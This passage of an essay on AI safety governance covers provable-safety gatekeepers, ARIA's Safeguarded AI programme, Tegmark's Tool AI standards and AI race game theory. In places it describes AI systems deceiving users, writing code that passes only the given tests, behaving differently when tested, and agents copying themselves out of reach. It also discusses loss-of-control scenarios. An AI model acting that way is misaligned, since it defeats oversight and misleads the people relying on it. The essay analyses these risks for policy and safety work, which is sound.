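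Tegmark and Omohundro also propose a hardware answer to the conversion form of the objection. Chips would not run any powerful program that lacked a proof of compliance, so someone who downloaded a model could not run it in a harmful loop. If terrorists wanted to make and spread a virus, the design software, the chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof before working. This would close the gap that Bengio leaves to law and security, but nearly every manufacturer would have to take part, and the chips people already own would not be covered.

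They also argue that proof is the only safe route. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, some way to violate it must exist, and a powerful AI may find it. For a computer with finitely many states this is right in principle, although the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write down. The argument is much weaker for the physical world, because a proof about a power station is a proof about a model of it, and the model can be wrong.

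### Mathematics and software

A mathematical theorem needs no model of the world that could be wrong, and its statement is the whole specification. When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote, the best automated prover they cited could prove 82.6% of the theorems in Metamath's library. By 2026, AI was producing computer-checked proofs for open research problems. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to trust the agents that found the proof or know those agents' goals.

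Software is the next easiest case, since the model has to cover only how the machine executes instructions and what an attacker can do. About a decade ago, the American defence research agency DARPA showed that verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, could withstand sustained attack by expert testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. Writing such proofs by hand took so much work that few others followed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple noted another advantage of having AI write them. An AI can pass a list of tests by writing code that works only for those tests, but a proof has to cover every case.

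Even here the model can leave something out. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Chip designers have long used formal verification, but they tend to prove smaller parts of a design correct and test the whole with random inputs.

### Physical and social harm

Critics of the programme mostly accept all this but doubt that it extends to bodies, ecosystems and societies. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, nobody could collect accurate enough data about starting conditions. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that proofs about biological harm would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because about 40 percent of our RNA is unknown.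 *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a proof based on current physics might no longer hold when physicists next revise their theories.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. Physics alone, they write, cannot tell anyone whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. Their main reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and they give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a controller proved safe in the model is safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least

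(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the grid model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any five-minute step. A day has 288 steps, so the guarantee is about 97% for a day and about 0.003% for a year. The actual controller may do far better, because many modelling errors are harmless, but no proof shows that it will. Even for one day, the guarantee allows a risk of about 3%, far above the limit of 1 in 100,000 in the grid example, so almost all of that risk comes from possible errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. This keeps *n* small but does not reduce ε.

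They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity. It doesn't follow that people could read such a model. Verification also requires more than an attack does, because a verifier has to rule out every plan that could work, while an attacker needs to predict only one that does.

A better reply is to seek a narrower guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make any pathogen on a given list. The proof would concern only the machine and the list, so it would not need a theory of the human body. The machine might still make a dangerous sequence that is not on the list.

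Even with a perfect world model, harm would still be difficult to specify. Engineers can write down what it means for a car not to hit anyone. Harmful advice from a chatbot is much harder to define, because the effect depends on who receives it and what they do next. A measurable stand-in, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a capable system optimises against it. The designers could instead forbid advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read a network's beliefs.

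Dalrymple's criteria for the first applications avoided most of these problems. They required that scientists already understand the phenomenon well and that small differences at the start not change the outcome too much. Supply chains and mobile phone networks are plausible candidates, but the general-purpose assistants that the leading companies sell, which talk to millions of people, are not.

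### The change of course

Dalrymple expected the limits to reduce the economic value of AI. In his model of the competition between countries and companies, they could still rationally agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such guarantees if making superhuman agents safe to release took less than 15 years, and if AI used within the guarantees delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. The programme's demonstrations were meant to persuade them that both conditions could be met.

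ARIA had intended to award £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning part of this plan, with Bengio as the programme's scientific director. Dalrymple cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In November 2025 he explained that each of the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations, and that he now thought much of what the grant would pay for would soon arrive anyway. The money went instead to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

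ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available." This concedes an important point to the conversion and competition forms of the objection. A gatekeeper contains a model only if people can't get an equally capable one without a gatekeeper. If they can, proofs are more useful for hardening the systems that such a model might attack.

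Nora Ammann, who took over as programme director, made the new strategy official in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and that the programme will instead work on making society more resilient. The combination of controller, monitor and backup remains one option for later work on physical systems. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects to test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. The projects' targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

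Ammann also lists an open question that limits the programme's best argument, which is that the checker can verify a proof regardless of who wrote it. But AI also helps to write the world model and the specification, and a false assumption there will pass every later check. People are supposed to catch such errors by auditing. Ammann thinks that how much of the work they can safely hand over still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. She therefore asks whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

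Dalrymple, now the programme's technical adviser, has become much more optimistic on this point, and he set out his views in two dialogues published in 2026. In *Is there a natural abstraction of good*, he and Alfour debate his claim that recent language models have grasped what it means to be good, which he thinks makes alignment much easier than he had believed. He argues that these models learn this because they absorb all of human literature before anyone trains them to pursue goals. He still cites AlphaZero, the game-playing program that learned by optimisation from scratch, as an example of how to build an amoral strategist. He therefore accepts the emergence form of the objection, in that he thinks values do emerge from prediction, but he thinks those values are mostly good.

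The evidence for this is thin. Dalrymple said he had regained his confidence by talking to the models, and granted that this should make some people suspicious, including his 2024 self. Gabriel Alfour objected that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt, and that they regularly try to deceive him. Dalrymple agreed that they often deceive users, and partly blamed the hostile instructions that companies give them.

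Davidad now thinks humans should not try to keep control of the long-term future, the aim that draws many people to tools and gatekeepers. He and Vals discuss this view in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*. He also thinks that AI systems improving themselves will probably converge on good values, and do so faster without humans in the loop. But he still put the risk at 5–8%, which he called unacceptable.

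## Tegmark's Tool AI: a line drawn by safety standards

Max Tegmark helped write the framework that relies on proof. Unlike Dalrymple, he still wants people to keep control of AI, and he would allow AI systems to be sold only if people can control them. He set out this plan in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), an essay against a strategy then gaining support among American security experts and in the AI industry. Under that strategy, a coalition of democracies would race China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tegmark defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people.

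Instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), Tegmark proposed building Tool AI, which he defines as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". Each country would set safety standards and allow any tool that met them, with few rules for the AI equivalent of a hammer and strict ones for the equivalent of fentanyl. AGI would fail these standards because nobody knows how to control it. Companies could not release it until they had shown that they could control it, just as a drug company cannot sell a new drug before the US Food and Drug Administration approves it. The rule would also give companies a reason to work on the problem, since whoever solved it could make a great deal of money.

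Tegmark proposes numerical standards like those for jet engines, which must fail less than once in a million hours, and nuclear reactors, which must melt down less than once in a million years. For AI that might escape control, the rules would cover development as well as release, as rules already do for biological research that could start a pandemic. Otherwise a company could run a dangerous model internally without selling it. In September 2026 Tegmark was still calling for an "FDA for AI", according to *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026).

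Tegmark counts self-driving cars as tools, although they are agents in the ordinary sense. He also counts today's military AI as a tool because commanders do not want to lose control of it, but this shows only that they would like it to be a tool.

### Aguirre's three circles

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, considers an AI's properties as well as whether people can control it. His diagram has three overlapping circles, for autonomy, generality and intelligence, with the danger where all three overlap. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, gives an example for each circle. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but not autonomous or very capable, and AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow.

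Aguirre counts AI outside the central overlap as a tool, though not always a safe one. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and need much more management. He would not allow AGI or superintelligence, which have all three, to be built. Another chapter, *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025), proposes how to prevent anyone from building AGI.

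According to a footnote, the circles are hard to keep apart because developers who push hard on one property tend to increase the others, and a very general and capable system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. Here a supporter of tools is stating the conversion form of the objection, that a tool can be turned into an agent. Aguirre suggests training models that plan badly, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make conversion harder, but a scaffold can do some of the planning itself and phrase its questions as requests for predictions.

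In early 2025, Tegmark thought tools were probably manageable as long as they stayed about as powerful as the leading systems of the day, most of which left important decisions to people. Since then, companies have built much stronger models and sold agents to the public.

### The exchange under the essay

Gordon Seidoh Worley challenged Tegmark's essay on LessWrong, asking about the many arguments that tool AI only looks safer. According to those arguments, a tool may still come to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and even a tool that people control can cause great harm. Tegmark replied that he had defined tool AI as controllable. Under his proposed standards, it would be illegal to release a system without a quantitative guarantee of control. Companies would have to provide the guarantee, so regulators would not have to prove danger. Governments already restrict who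 may use controllable but destructive products, such as plastic explosives.

Worley replied that this definition was very unusual, since most people who hear "tool AI" think of something like a hammer, which does nothing on its own. Tegmark's definition ignores agency, so an agent working independently would count as a tool if someone controlled it, in a sense Tegmark never specified. Worley thought the proposal renamed what the field already called safe, aligned or controllable AI, and amounted to little more than advice to build AI safely.

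Another commenter objected that even a controllable tool can help someone build an uncontrollable AI, since a benign "superassistant" could produce world-ending code in response to a single query. Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would presumably ban fully unrestricted superassistants but allow more limited ones, which could still be very helpful.

Worley is right about the name, but the definition is useful. Like Dalrymple's gatekeeper, it applies the same test to tools and agents, so a regulator would not have to tell them apart. But any assurance that the word "tool" seemed to offer now has to come from the test of control. Aguirre partly specifies that test. He asks that people stay closely involved in what a system does, and that any autonomous system come with limits on its scope and a guarantee that those limits will hold. By a guarantee he means a numerical probability of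 an event and a reason to believe the number.

### Testing a personal agent

A personal agent that answers a user's email and makes purchases is not a tool by Karnofsky's definition. On Aguirre's diagram it is autonomous and fairly general, and each improvement in the underlying model moves it closer to the centre. Under Tegmark's rule it could still be a tool if its maker could show that the chance of losing control was low enough.

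The maker would first have to say what losing control means. Some failures are easy to define and prevent. A bank can refuse any payment above $50 from the agent, and an email provider can cut off the agent's access when the user presses a stop button. Both limits are ordinary software outside the AI, and engineers can test that software or even prove it correct. Messages are harder to limit, because an agent that cannot spend more than $50 can still write to the user's accountant and ask for a transfer of $5,000.

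If 10 million people each ran the agent for an hour a day, and it met the jet-engine standard of one failure in a million hours, there would be ten failures a day. People might tolerate ten unwanted purchases, but not ten agents copying themselves to servers where nobody can stop them. Many failures could also happen together, because every copy runs the same model and one malicious web page might fool thousands of them in an afternoon.

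A company could test for the jet-engine rate. If an agent fails at random once in a million hours, the chance of three million hours without a failure is *e*⁻³, or about 5%. Three million hours without a failure would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails no more often than that. Ten thousand copies could finish the test in 300 hours, less than two weeks. The result would hold only if the agent behaved in use as it did in the test, and it might behave differently if it recognised the test. This method also cannot measure the rate of the worst failures, because a single one would be the disaster. The maker would need something like Dalrymple's proofs for those, and such proofs are weakest where harm depends on how other people respond.

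A regulator could still approve a narrower product, which makes purchases up to a spending cap but drafts emails for the user to approve before they are sent. Someone who sends 20 emails a day and spends 15 seconds checking each would lose five minutes a day. That loss is small compared with what Branwen's trading firm loses by keeping a human in charge. A legal line could therefore hold for this product with a tolerable loss of time, as long as no competitor could sell a version without the approval step. The law would have to cover the model as well as the product, because anyone could run a published model without the approval step. For that reason, Aguirre wants strong restrictions on the public release of powerful systems.

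### Why a country might limit itself

A government that accepts the case for safety standards might still fear that its rivals will not. Tegmark replies that limits serve each country's own interest. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes and its AI takes power from everyone. Countries adopted standards for drugs and aircraft for their own benefit and coordinated them later. Tegmark expects the United States and China to do the same with AI, and then to press other countries to follow.

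An invented example shows what this argument needs. Two countries each choose whether to limit AI or race. If both limit, each scores 0. If someone wins the race and keeps control, the winner gains 10 and the other country loses 10. If the AI escapes control, each loses 100. The chance of escape is 20% if one country races, and 25% if both do, because they cut corners. The first country's average results are then:

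| | Rival limits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0 | −28 |
| Race | −12 | −25 |

If the rival limits itself, the country does best to do the same, which supports Tegmark. But if the rival races, the country does slightly better by racing too. With these numbers, a country should limit itself only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will do so.

That conclusion depends on how large the government thinks the danger is. If the chance of escape were 5%, a country would do better to race even if its rival held back. Tegmark observes that supporters of the race, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accept that AI could take over but expect to keep control themselves.

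Whether a country should limit itself also depends on how bad defeat would be. A commenter suspected that Amodei considered permanent authoritarian rule more likely than loss of control. Tegmark answered that building an AGI nobody could control would still be crazy, and that both sides could keep improving controllable AI and deter each other, much as nuclear powers do now. In the example, if the harm from defeat is 80 instead of 10, mutual limits are still better than cheating on them, but a country should limit itself only if it is at least 73% sure that its rival will too.

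Verification therefore matters most between governments that fear each other, but it is hard. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a data centre that trains a medical tool may look the same from above as one that trains AGI. Aguirre proposes a large government programme to build security mechanisms into chips and improve methods of formal proof. Inspectors would still need a test of control that both governments trusted. Formal proof is disputed even for locks, which are much simpler than AGI. Another comment under Tegmark's essay mentions a bet between two researchers, due to be settled in 2027, on whether formal proof can produce three locks that nobody can open illegitimately.

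Companies have a financial incentive to build risky agents, because a company keeps the revenue while everyone shares the danger. Tegmark argues that, for now, AGI would add little to what tools can deliver. Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this a real drawback, but adds that people can still collect the benefits later if they wait. That is a good reason for humanity to wait, but a company that waits alone may lose its customers.

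### The law in late 2026

No major government required anything like Tegmark's proof in late 2026. The United States had an accord with AI companies that critics considered too weak. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Tegmark would also have companies show that their products are safe, but a regulator would set the standard. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reports that investors and founders at a technology gathering in San Francisco were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. Tegmark saw more promise in Congress. He told Cirrone that concern was finally breaking through in Washington, after a bipartisan Senate briefing and a conference that featured both Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders.

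Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. This fits Tegmark's claim that countries regulate AI for their own reasons, though the assessment deals mainly with what chatbots say and has little to do with losing control of agents. In October the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said his government would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Such a system would help after something had gone wrong, but would not limit what companies release. The two presidents met in November, and China's account of the talks said both countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). This is close to Tegmark's definition of a tool, but it doesn't include a test for whether a system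 meets it.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the product-safety law Tegmark wants. It requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to meet safety requirements before sale. But an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk list does not include answering email or shopping. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, but does not require them to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

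### Whether Tegmark has changed his mind

In October 2026 Tegmark told the science communicator Brian Keating that people should regard superintelligent AI as a new species and not just as a tool, according to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026). He described a species as something that can preserve its complexity and copy itself. He cited a recent incident in which, he said, AI agents had cooperated, suspected one another of cheating and come into conflict. He added that people keep horses because they find them useful or pleasant but kill ants that get in the way, and that superintelligent robots might treat people like the ants.

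This does not alter the proposal. *The Hopium Wars* had already compared AGI to a new species and excluded it from the category of tools because nobody could control it.

In June 2025 Tegmark said that people were much closer to knowing how to build such AI than how to control it, in an interview reposted as Lifeboat's *Max Tegmark* (2025). He went further on 31 October 2026, telling the newspaper Corriere della Sera that AI was already out of control, according to L'Italiano's *«L'Ai è già fuori controllo»* (2026). He described Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as prisoners of the same race and called on governments to intervene, as summarised in Zazoom's *Max Tegmark lancia l'allarme sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026).

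If he meant that nobody controls the race between companies, his proposal still holds and has become more urgent. But he may also have meant that nobody controls the agents themselves, as the title of his November Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control*, suggests. By his definition, agents that their makers cannot control are not tools, so his standards would require removing any already on sale as well as keeping new ones off the market. The FDA can withdraw a drug, so his model allows for this. But withdrawing a product that millions of people use is much harder politically than refusing to approve a new one.
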